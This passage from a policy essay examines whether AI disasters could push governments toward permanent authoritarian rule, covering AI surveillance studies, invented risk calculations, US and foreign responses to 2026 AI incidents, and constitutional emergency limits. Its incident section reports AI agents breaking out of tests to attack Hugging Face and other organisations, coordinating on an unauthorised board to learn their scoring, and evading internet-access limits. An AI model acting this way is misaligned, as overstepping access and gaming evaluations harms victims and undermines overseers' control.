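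The disagreement is partly about how much worse lock-in is than a disaster. Suppose permanent surveillance would lower the chance of a devastating but survivable attack from 10 to 5 per cent, and raise the chance of lock-in from 1 to 2 per cent. The surveillance would do more harm than good if lock-in was more than five times as bad as the attack. People who care about the distant future would probably think lock-in far worse than that. But if the attack could cause human extinction, lowering its chance by five percentage points would matter much more than raising the chance of lock-in by one.

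The two sides also disagree about facts. Bostrom's argument applies to AI only if harmful uses require few resources, defences are weak and no narrower measure would work. For example, governments can inspect large data centres instead of monitoring people's homes if a dangerous model runs only in those centres, but not if it can run on a laptop. Surveillance could also protect democracy in some cases. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it might expose people who are plotting a coup.

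### AI surveillance in practice

Surveillance helps a ruler prevent revolt mainly by stopping his opponents from coordinating. Hanson (2021), in *Will tech help totalitarians?*, notes that governments fall when people who together have enough military power coordinate a rebellion. Totalitarian governments therefore control schools and news and plant spies to stop people from discussing rebellion. They watch their own officials even more closely.

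Spying on a whole population used to take a lot of people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time employees and even more informers in a country of 16 million. According to Rozenshtein, AI lets 20 people on Project Maven, an American military programme that analyses video, do work that used to take 2,000. With the same reduction, the Stasi would have needed about 900 employees.

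*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, is the best-known test of whether AI surveillance reduces protest. The economists used a database of news reports to identify about 9,000 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and picked out the facial recognition contracts from almost three million government purchasing contracts signed from 2013 to 2019. They found that after unrest in an area, its government bought more facial recognition in the following quarter, along with more high-resolution cameras.

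It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy cameras where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make cameras appear to cause protests. Beraja and his colleagues avoided this problem by using differences in the weather, as the studies of African droughts did. People protest more in some kinds of weather than in others, and weather that usually encouraged protest led to less unrest in areas that had bought more facial recognition than it did elsewhere.

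This evidence is good but not conclusive. Although the weather was random, the purchases were not, so areas with more cameras may also have had more police or better-organised party committees. News reports may also miss more protests where control is tightest. The researchers also found that companies with government contracts produced about 49 per cent more software in the two years after winning them, which suggests that repression may help pay for better surveillance technology.

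The study covers facial recognition from before the spread of large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. Newer AI can also read messages, transcribe calls and summarise what it finds, so the results may understate what police can do now. But protesters can also adapt by wearing masks or leaving their phones at home.

Older digital surveillance seems to have changed how officials treated people. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu Xu (2021) studied a Chinese police programme that began before modern AI and found that local governments with more digital surveillance arrested more political activists and spent less on public services. If officials know who their critics are, they can arrest those few people instead of trying to please everyone, so surveillance can harm the public even when nobody protests.

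A more recent study covers more countries but provides less evidence about effects. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They include American number-plate readers, British facial recognition vans, and the platform Chinese police use in Xinjiang to flag people as suspicious. The study uses audits, contracts, official statements and investigative journalism to trace each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use.

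The researchers expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found similar ones in both. Police gained access to data that other agencies had collected for other purposes, and users ignored steps meant to keep a human in charge. Centralised systems, especially in the army and security services, often escaped formal oversight. Where many agencies and companies shared a system, it was hard to hold any of them responsible.

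Sania and colleagues chose only systems that were used for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information and had enough public documents in English. Their comparison can therefore show how misuse happens but not how common it is, and it does not measure whether any system kept a ruler in power. The Dutch case is partly encouraging, because Amsterdam dropped an algorithm for selecting welfare applications to investigate after it still showed bias in a pilot.

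### From fewer protests to permanent rule

Preventing protests in one city is much easier than keeping a regime in power forever. China's Covid protests of November 2022 spread despite years of investment in surveillance. East Germany's rulers had enough information from the Stasi to find most dissidents, but they fell in 1989 after the Soviet Union made clear that its troops would not save them. They could not use that information to replace Soviet support or to get officers to fire on crowds of tens of thousands.

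Even small yearly risks make permanent control hard to achieve. A hypothetical regime might face five independent dangers: a coup, a revolt, economic collapse, foreign defeat and a failed succession. If each had a 1 per cent chance of ending the regime in any year, the regime would have about a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting a century. If surveillance completely removed the danger of revolt, that chance would rise only to about 1.8 per cent.

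If AI removed four of the five dangers, the regime would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its total yearly risk of falling would have to be about 0.07 per cent. So even a good study showing that cameras reduce protest supports only a small part of the argument that AI could make a regime permanent.

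Real dangers to a regime are not independent, which could either help or hurt it. A system that reads everyone's messages could uncover plots for both coups and revolts, so the same investment might reduce several risks. But if the regime relied on one AI system for its army, police and economy, a single fault could bring down all three.

### How AI could mislead or betray a ruler

Dictators often have bad information because people are afraid to tell them the truth, as Indira Gandhi probably found in 1977. AI could give them better information by analysing what people do instead of what they tell officials, for example by tracking food purchases to find out whether a harvest has failed.

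Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace doubt that AI would help an autocrat much. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), they argued that it could make dictators' mistakes worse. Democracies get independent information from elections, newspapers and courts. An autocrat's AI learns from data that censorship and fear have distorted, and he may mistake its output for neutral evidence that he was right. People also write less honestly in private messages as he monitors them more closely.

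The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI might help a central government process far more information than the Soviet planners could, according to *Totalitarianism*, a summary of part of his book *Nexus*. But he doubts this would make such a regime stable, because mistakes pile up if nobody can tell the leader that he is wrong.

But mistakes do not always bring down a regime. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Bad information is a bigger threat to a ruler who faces elections or strong rivals than to one who has disarmed his opponents. If AI gave a ruler a loyal army as well as bad advice, his people might suffer from his mistakes for a very long time.

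A ruler would also depend on whoever supplied his AI. Most countries do not build frontier models or the advanced chips that run them, so a foreign company or government might be able to cut off the supply or secretly design the software to serve someone else. Even with local suppliers, the engineers who maintain the systems could become as powerful as the generals they replaced. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a successful cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of it, whereas an army of human soldiers can't be taken over this way.

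Models that anyone can download for free reduce some of this dependence. Rozenshtein notes that the Department of Government Efficiency used one of them, Meta's Llama 2, so Meta had no way to refuse. A government with its own copy of a model could keep using it for years without an update. But the government would still need electricity and replacement chips, and rivals with newer systems would gradually gain an advantage.

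### A worked example

Every number in this example of the five steps is invented. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a survivable AI disaster in the next thirty years. For each later step, the table gives a central, a low and a high guess if the disaster happens, and one guess if it does not. To keep the comparison simple, assume that lock-in can come only through these steps, although powers can expand for any reason.

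| Step, if the previous ones have happened | After a disaster | Low guess | High guess | Without a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers expand | 90% | 80% | 95% | 50% |
| The powers persist | 60% | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| Their holders become entrenched | 10% | 2% | 30% | 8% |
| Entrenchment becomes lock-in | 2% | 0.1% | 20% | 2% |
| **All four steps** | **0.108%** | | | **0.072%** |

With the central guesses, about one disaster in 930 leads to lock-in. Doubling the probability of any step would double this result, but the guesses for the early steps span a narrow range. Moving only the chance that powers expand from its low guess to its high one raises the result from 0.096 to 0.114 per cent. Doing the same with only the last step raises it from 0.005 to 1.08 per cent, a factor of about 200. Better evidence about whether governments expand their powers after a disaster would therefore tell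 us little about the total risk, because nearly all the uncertainty is in entrenchment and lock-in.

Lock-in follows 0.108 per cent of the time with a disaster and 0.072 per cent of the time without one, so the disaster adds 0.036 percentage points, a third of the first figure. Without a disaster, powers expand less often, but those that do expand are more likely to persist, since nobody introduced them as temporary. Multiplying the added risk by the 20 per cent chance of a disaster gives 0.0072 per cent, or about 1 in 14,000.

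A different guess about entrenchment would reverse the result. If people blamed the government for the disaster and voted it out, the chance of entrenchment might be 6 per cent instead of 10. Lock-in would then follow a disaster about 0.065 per cent of the time, less often than in the calm world.

In this example the last step has the same probability in both worlds, so it affects how much the disaster changes the risk of lock-in, but not whether the disaster raises or lowers that risk. To learn whether an AI disaster would make lock-in more likely, researchers should study how disasters change the chances of the three earlier steps, which are expansion, persistence and entrenchment. They should study the last step to judge how worried to be about lock-in in general.

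### Published estimates

Published estimates are not much better founded than these invented ones, though the people who made them believe them. By what he called a guess, Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. His estimate rises to 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1 per cent if the number does not fall. If those were the only two possibilities, his 5 per cent would imply about a one in five chance of a single world government. Anyone who thinks a single government is much less likely than that should have a lower estimate than his.

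80,000 Hours estimated a chance of about 0.3 per cent that somebody permanently entrenches their control over about the next century. It multiplied three rough guesses: a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody then tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds.

The second guess gives a 25 per cent chance that anyone would try to make their rule permanent once it was possible. That seems low, because the same article describes rulers who tried to extend their lives with elixirs and blood transfusions. Raising the chance of an attempt to 90 per cent would bring the total to 1.1 per cent. But many of the extra attempts would be feeble, which is a reason to lower the chance of success.

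The two estimates are closer than they look because they cover different periods. A constant risk of 0.3 per cent per century would add up to about 3 per cent over a thousand years, not far below Caplan's 5 per cent. This agreement is weak evidence, since both figures are guesses based on the same few arguments.

David Althaus, who has written about the danger of malevolent leaders, quoted the 80,000 Hours estimate as about 1 in 30,000. The article now gives about 1 in 330, which is roughly a hundred times higher. He may have misread it, or 80,000 Hours may have revised it. Althaus thought the chance that a totalitarian regime would control a significant fraction of humanity's future was considerably higher than the estimate he quoted, but said he had not thought much about it. That outcome is broader because it would include permanent rule over one large country.

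Forethought put the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at more than one in three. In such an explosion, AI systems would speed up the research that improves AI, which might make lock-in possible. Someone who accepts that figure might raise the first of the 80,000 Hours guesses, but it is not evidence about whether a ruler would try to make his power permanent or would succeed.

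These are all estimates of total risk, whatever its cause. None compares the risk with and without an AI disaster, so they don't show how much a disaster would add.

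## Government and company responses to the AI incidents of 2026

No AI disaster has yet tested whether governments expand their powers afterwards, but several smaller incidents in 2026 gave some early evidence. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. In August, an investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test would score them.

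On 30 July the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In one case, a malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. Another of the year's incidents involved access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

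These incidents are a weak test of the argument because none came near the minimum harm for a survivable AI disaster, which is dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed their part in the breaches, so officials had no hidden enemy to find and little excuse to monitor the public.

If a government takes no sweeping powers after incidents like these, that is only slight evidence against a ratchet, although taking them would be strong evidence for one. As an invented example, a power-hungry government might seize new powers after such a small incident 20 per cent of the time, and a restrained government 5 per cent of the time. Seeing no seizure would then lower the odds that a government is power-hungry by only about 16 per cent.

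### The American government before July

The American government's most forceful actions against an AI developer in 2026 came before the break-in at Hugging Face, and none needed a state of emergency. They began with a dispute over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, which barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, if Anthropic did not agree.

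The Defense Production Act gives the president powers of very different strength, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. President Joe Biden used the mildest to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. A stronger power lets the government have its orders for a product filled before those of other customers. The strongest lets the government decide how a company's goods and services are distributed and force the company to accept a contract, a power that presidents have hardly used since the Korean War.

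Whether the act could force Anthropic to comply depended on what Hegseth wanted. If he wanted the same model without the contract's restrictions, the government could argue that it was asking for an existing product on new terms. A model retrained to remove its safeguards would look much more like a new product, which the act does not clearly let the government demand. But the threat could work even if the government's legal authority was doubtful. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who wrote that sometimes "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage".

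Lawfare reported that within days the administration had apparently dropped the threat and taken more drastic steps. It designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from all business with it, including non-military work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record for these actions "slim". A California judge had already blocked the wider ban by April, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington had left the Pentagon's own designation in force while it heard the case. After one ruling against the designation, a Pentagon official insisted that it still applied to the department and its suppliers, according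 to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has more to do with authoritarian rule than anything the American government did after the July break-in. Anthropic refused to let the military use its systems for mass surveillance, and officials threatened the company with a law written for military manufacturing. The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that nobody elected Anthropic to decide what the armed forces may do. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the limits.

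On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It was a response to the hacking abilities of new models, and works as follows:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
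3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Trump's AI executive order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. Its scope shrank before he signed it. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days of access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

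Ten days later the government did stop the release of two models, using a different law. In a letter Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone worldwide (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

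The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the models were. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models. But it later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. That makes it less likely that the government acted purely out of hostility to Anthropic, though Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

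The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. Commerce had also said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January the House had passed a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted soon after the order that the government had not published it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

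Commerce first exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The government had used a shutdown power and given it up within eighteen days, before any of its officials knew of the break-in at Hugging Face.

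### The American government after July

Companies imposed the first restrictions after the break-in. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models more widely. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the company's limits.

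An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as self-policing. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees both checks.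 The accord says only that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on the same day, requiring federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order does not change existing regulation, according to Mondaq, a legal news site, but officials must also draft a new legal definition for Congress to consider. Another order set up a single website where a chatbot helps people reach federal services. Each agency keeps control of its own records, which matters because a merged database would be far more useful for surveillance.

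On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders come from the FTC, the Pentagon and the office that manages federal employees. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The force's tasks under its charter also include reviewing how the government learns of AI incidents and recommending a stronger federal response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

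Putting an intelligence chief in charge makes some sense, since the main danger so far has been hacking. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that Clayton had set up a law firm's cybersecurity practice and prosecuted espionage cases. But his agencies work in secret and would gain from any new surveillance the force recommended. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also supposed to consult companies that his commission is investigating. So far the force can advise and coordinate, but it has no new power to make a company do anything.

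The Justice Department set up a separate task force under a memorandum of 13 October. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says federal prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before opening an investigation involving AI, bringing charges or settling a case. This could prevent prosecutors from undermining each other's work. It could also help political appointees protect a friendly company or pursue an unfriendly one, because the attorney general or people he chooses lead the task force.

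| Date in 2026 | What happened | Could a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| February and March | The Pentagon threatens Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, then designates it a supply chain risk | It could refuse the contract terms, but at great cost |
| 2 June | An order creates classified tests and early government access | Yes |
| 12 to 30 June | An export order takes two Anthropic models offline | No, except by suing |
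| **11 to 13 July** | **OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face** | |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Yes |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | It places no duties on companies |
| 5 November | The Justice Department announces its task force | It creates no new offences |

The American government therefore used less compulsion after the July break-in than before it. Before the break-in, fear of what the models could do had been enough to prompt classified tests and a shutdown order, much as Hendrycks and colleagues' account would suggest.

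In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents and how federal agencies use AI for surveillance. Members of both parties have also formed a House group to quickly assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress. An executive that wanted to exploit the next incident would therefore face opponents with the power to demand its documents, unlike in July.

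The new Congress may also expand the government's powers. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting her FRONTIER Act bill to require more reports of safety incidents and more audits of AI systems that help build new ones. A group of business leaders wants the government to be able to halt the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. These laws would be public and courts could review them, but a later president would inherit the powers they grant.

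### Australia, the European Union and China

Australia's government had decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws and a new AI safety institute instead of passing a general AI act. Ordinary privacy and computer crime laws can deal with access to a health insurance portal, but they would be less suited to a dangerous model spreading across many countries, where a government might need to act within hours.

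The European Union had rules for AI incidents before July 2026. Zhang and colleagues describe its code of practice for general AI models, which companies can follow to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. A company that signs the code must report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting fault. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, so a strict deadline helps only if companies can tell what their own systems are doing. OpenAI took until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, to conclude that its agents were probably responsible.

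China had gone furthest in preparing for an AI emergency. It included AI security incidents in its national emergency plan of February 2025, and that September a national standards committee issued detailed guidelines for companies. The guidelines divide incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. They cover what companies should do before, during and after an emergency, and recommend automatic monitoring of all of a model's inputs and outputs. Such monitoring could detect people organising protests as well as people designing weapons.

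China's government already had political control over chatbots before the incidents of 2026. Since 2023, companies have had to register models that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and pass a security assessment before releasing them. The assessment covers whether the model upholds "core socialist values". A disaster might therefore add less to political control in China than in a democracy, but there would be fewer courts and opposition politicians to limit whatever it did add.

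These differences had little to do with the July break-in, since the policies all came earlier. The European rules require companies to report incidents to officials, whereas China's also help officials control what people can say to an AI system, and only that control would be much use to a government that wanted to entrench itself.

### How a disaster could strengthen AI companies

The accord left most of the work of preventing another break-in to the companies whose models might cause one. Companies hire their own auditors, and the accord gives no official the power to stop the release of a model that an auditor finds unsafe. The companies did accept some deadlines. In December, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* that they had promised to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year, and that their board committees would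 meet by 31 January 2027.

Self-policing may still be better than nothing, and companies know their own models best. OpenAI also paused without being ordered to, even though the pauses were costly. But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume when a rival catches up. If the companies agree to slow down together, they may break competition law. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and that the accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may add to the legal risk.

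Companies also gain power by choosing who may use their strongest models. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, with the government's approval, to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI released its new models to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. A bank in such a group can find flaws in its software before criminals do, and sooner than its competitors can find theirs, which gives it a good reason to stay on friendly terms with the supplier and the White House.

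There is a strong security case for giving infrastructure operators early access to new models. Suppose a model can find a serious flaw in the software that runs power stations, an operator needs three weeks to install the repair, and criminals with the same model would need one week to exploit the flaw. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the power station is exposed for two weeks. If the operator gets it 30 days early, the repair is finished before the criminals start. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about the government's review, which may reveal weaknesses and ways to misuse a model before the public gets it. But it warns that a company could decline to take part, and that a government store of sensitive model details would attract hackers.

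Restricted access best protects the public when it is brief and the reasons for it are disclosed. The June order asks for up to 30 days of restricted access, but the tests and the threshold for a covered model are secret. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that Congress needed to see it to write good laws. In The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), the engineer Stephen Pimentel described the order as a security compact between the government and a few developers. He noted that rural hospitals and small banks, which the order promises to protect, have no staff cleared to read classified warnings.

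Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, because publishing a test for cyber weapons could help people build them. But the NSA used secrecy in its telephone records programme to stretch a law without Congress or the public seeing how far. Officials could publish the rules for choosing partners, and how many companies they have turned down, without revealing how to attack anything.

A government that relies on a few suppliers may find them hard to discipline. Even after the Pentagon called Anthropic a risk to national security, it planned to use the company's services for another six months. But other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, which made it easier to punish Anthropic for refusing. A company can therefore set limits on surveillance only if its rivals insist on the same limits.

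A hypothetical case shows how far such dependence could go, even without an AI incident. The chief executive of a major chipmaker resigns over an affair with a suspected foreign agent, and the company's market value falls sharply within days. The president lobbies the board, which reinstates the chief executive.

The Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had considered using the Defense Production Act to pressure Nvidia, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. The act does not let anyone appoint a chief executive, but officials could have threatened to make Nvidia divert more of its production to the military. An unnamed Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, and Nvidia's board reportedly did not see them as a threat. If the report is right, officials twice in one year considered using a wartime law against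 companies that supply AI or its chips, neither time because of an AI disaster.

New safety rules could also protect large companies from competition. If audits and security tests cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a company with $50 million would spend 40 per cent. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as California and New York have done. But a small company would lose this protection when it tried to build a frontier model and so become a serious competitor.

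Large companies may also want such rules for honest reasons. Days before the June order against his company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside tests showed to be unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Such a law would constrain Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Any company with close friends in government would also have a great deal to gain from weak protection against favouritism.

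### How well the record fits the ratchet

Higgs's theory begins with a rapid expansion of government power in a crisis. After July the federal government set up two task forces and asked companies to police themselves, which expanded its power too little to show whether that power would shrink again afterward. The June shutdown order is a better test, because a government frightened by a new technology took a striking new power. It gave the models back within three weeks, much faster than the American government gave back the railways after the First World War.

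The June order may still have lasting effects. If Commerce can treat access to a model as an export, it can do the same to any other company that offers AI over the internet. Harvard Law Review argued that the order exceeded the department's authority, partly because it targeted whole models rather than particular dangerous outputs. But the legal challenge was no longer urgent once the controls were lifted. A future president could send the same letter, citing June 2026 as a precedent, and the recipient would again have to decide within hours whether to obey.

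The Defense Production Act is a clearer example of a power that grew after its emergency ended. Congress passed it in 1950 for the Korean War and has extended it many times. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to turn the law into a general tool for supporting favoured industries. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that opposes most economic intervention, but Hegseth did threaten an AI company with the law in 2026.

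These events also fit poorly with Posner and Vermeule's expectation that powers rise and fall with the threat. Officials ordered the shutdown when they had evidence of what a model might do, and lifted the order once the company had promised better security. By August the public knew that AI agents had broken into several organisations, but the accord the government arranged at the end of September was voluntary. Trump's opposition to regulation and his fear of falling behind China explain this better than the level of danger does. A president with other views might have used the same incidents to demand permanent control of the strongest models.

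An executive that already has broad powers has little need to ask for new ones after an incident. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, during Covid, democracies whose leaders could easily rule by decree were less likely to declare an emergency. The American government could threaten a company, blacklist it and shut down its models under laws that existed before 2026. Counting only new emergency laws after July would therefore understate the government's response.

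In early 2027, the Super Intelligence Force's report could recommend making the government's early access to frontier models compulsory. If Congress or the president agrees, the July break-in will have helped turn a voluntary arrangement into a lasting power. Compulsory access could still be a sensible response to dangerous models, especially if Congress took decisions about individual companies away from the White House.

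## Legal limits on emergency powers and how well they work

Nine out of ten modern constitutions have rules for emergencies, according to Bjørnskov and colleagues, which set out who may declare one and what extra powers the government then has. Some rules are meant to stop a government from taking powers without good reason, and others to make it give them back or to keep its leaders from using them to stay in office. These limits apply only if the government declares an emergency. In June 2026, the American government used export law to shut down two AI models without declaring one, so the limits did not apply.

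### What each limit should stop

| Limit | What it should stop | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | Expansion on a pretext | Describe a protest as a rebellion |
| Declaration by someone else | Expansion by the person who will use the powers | Put an ally in the declaring office |
| Legislative approval | Expansion without wide support | Act first and ask when refusal is hardest |
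| Expiry date | Persistence by neglect | Renew by routine, or move the powers into ordinary law |
| Court review | Use of powers beyond what the law allows | Withdraw a measure before the judges rule |
| Rights that nobody can suspend | Abuse and entrenchment | Jail opponents on ordinary criminal charges |
| Ban on changing the constitution | Entrenchment | Change it as soon as the emergency ends |
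| Inquiry afterwards | Persistence and repetition | Keep the records secret |

A vague trigger for emergency powers, such as the "internal disturbance" that Indira Gandhi relied on, covers almost anything. A very narrow trigger may leave out a disaster that nobody foresaw, which tempts the government to stretch some other law. Johnson explains that Germany's constitution defines four kinds of emergency, each with its own conditions, to avoid both problems.

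The idea of having one person declare an emergency and another use the powers goes back to the Roman Republic. A consul normally named someone else as dictator to deal with a crisis, for at most six months. This worked for about three centuries, but Sulla and Caesar later revived the office with armies behind them and ignored the time limit. Germany formally had the same separation in 1933, but President Hindenburg signed the decree that Hitler's government wanted.

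Judges can ask whether the conditions for an emergency existed and whether a particular measure was necessary. They often lack the information to answer, and few want to be blamed for a second attack. In *The Pandemic Constitution*, Abiri and Guidi describe judges' response to Covid restrictions as incoherent and ineffective. Johnson notes that after 2015 France's highest administrative court said it would apply its strictest test to emergency measures, but that judges often used a weaker one.

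International law also bars governments from suspending some rights, even in an emergency. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, allows no exceptions to its bans on torture and slavery. But its list of rights that can't be suspended leaves out free speech, public assembly and voting, which people need to remove a government. The American Convention on Human Rights, which covers much of Latin America, does not allow governments to suspend the right to take part in government.

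Some constitutions forbid their own amendment during an emergency. Albert and Roznai point out in *Emergency Unamendability* that such a ban can stop leaders from exploiting a crisis but can also stop them from adapting the constitution to deal with the crisis. A ban would have applied to some of the worst cases, since India in the 1970s, Turkey in 2017 and El Salvador in 2025 changed their constitutions under emergency rule. President Erdoğan could still have held Turkey's referendum after lifting the emergency, but he might well have lost it.

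Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 combines several of these limits. In February 2022 the government used it against truck drivers who had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings in protest at Covid rules. The House of Commons approved the emergency by 185 votes to 151, and the government ended it after nine days, while the Senate was still debating it. The act also requires an inquiry after every emergency. The judge who led this inquiry concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal test, but a federal court ruled in 2024 that it had not. Ministers had to defend their reasons in public, unlike the officials who ran the NSA's telephone records programme.

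### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman's proposal of 2004 would make an emergency harder to continue than to begin. After a major terrorist attack, the president could act alone for a week or two. Congress could then approve the emergency by a simple majority for about two months. Each renewal would last another two months and need more votes than the one before, up to a maximum of 80 per cent. In the House of Representatives, with all 435 members voting, the numbers would be:

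| Vote | Share needed | Votes needed | Members who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | More than 50% | 218 | 218 |
| First renewal | 60% | 261 | 175 |
| Second renewal | 70% | 305 | 131 |
| Every later renewal | 80% | 348 | 88 |

Suppose 300 members support the emergency after the attack and none changes their mind. The emergency passes the first two votes and fails the third, about four months after Congress first approved it. To extend it, the president would have to persuade at least five opponents that the danger still justified the powers.

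Ackerman added other protections. Opposition parties would have special access to information about how the government was using its emergency powers, so they could judge whether to renew those powers. The government could hold suspects without evidence for 45 to 60 days, but it could not torture them, and it would have to compensate the innocent. It could not censor political speech. If Congress let the emergency lapse, courts would immediately begin hearing detainees' petitions for release.

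In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) criticized Ackerman's plan for, among other things, leaving unclear what powers an emergency would bring apart from detention. They imagined hackers shutting down the power grid of the north-eastern United States for a month in winter, causing thousands of people to freeze to death. The government would need quite different powers to respond to this than to find a suicide bomber. Powers fixed by law in advance might not suit the crisis, but if Congress waited to choose them, it would have to do so when panic was greatest.

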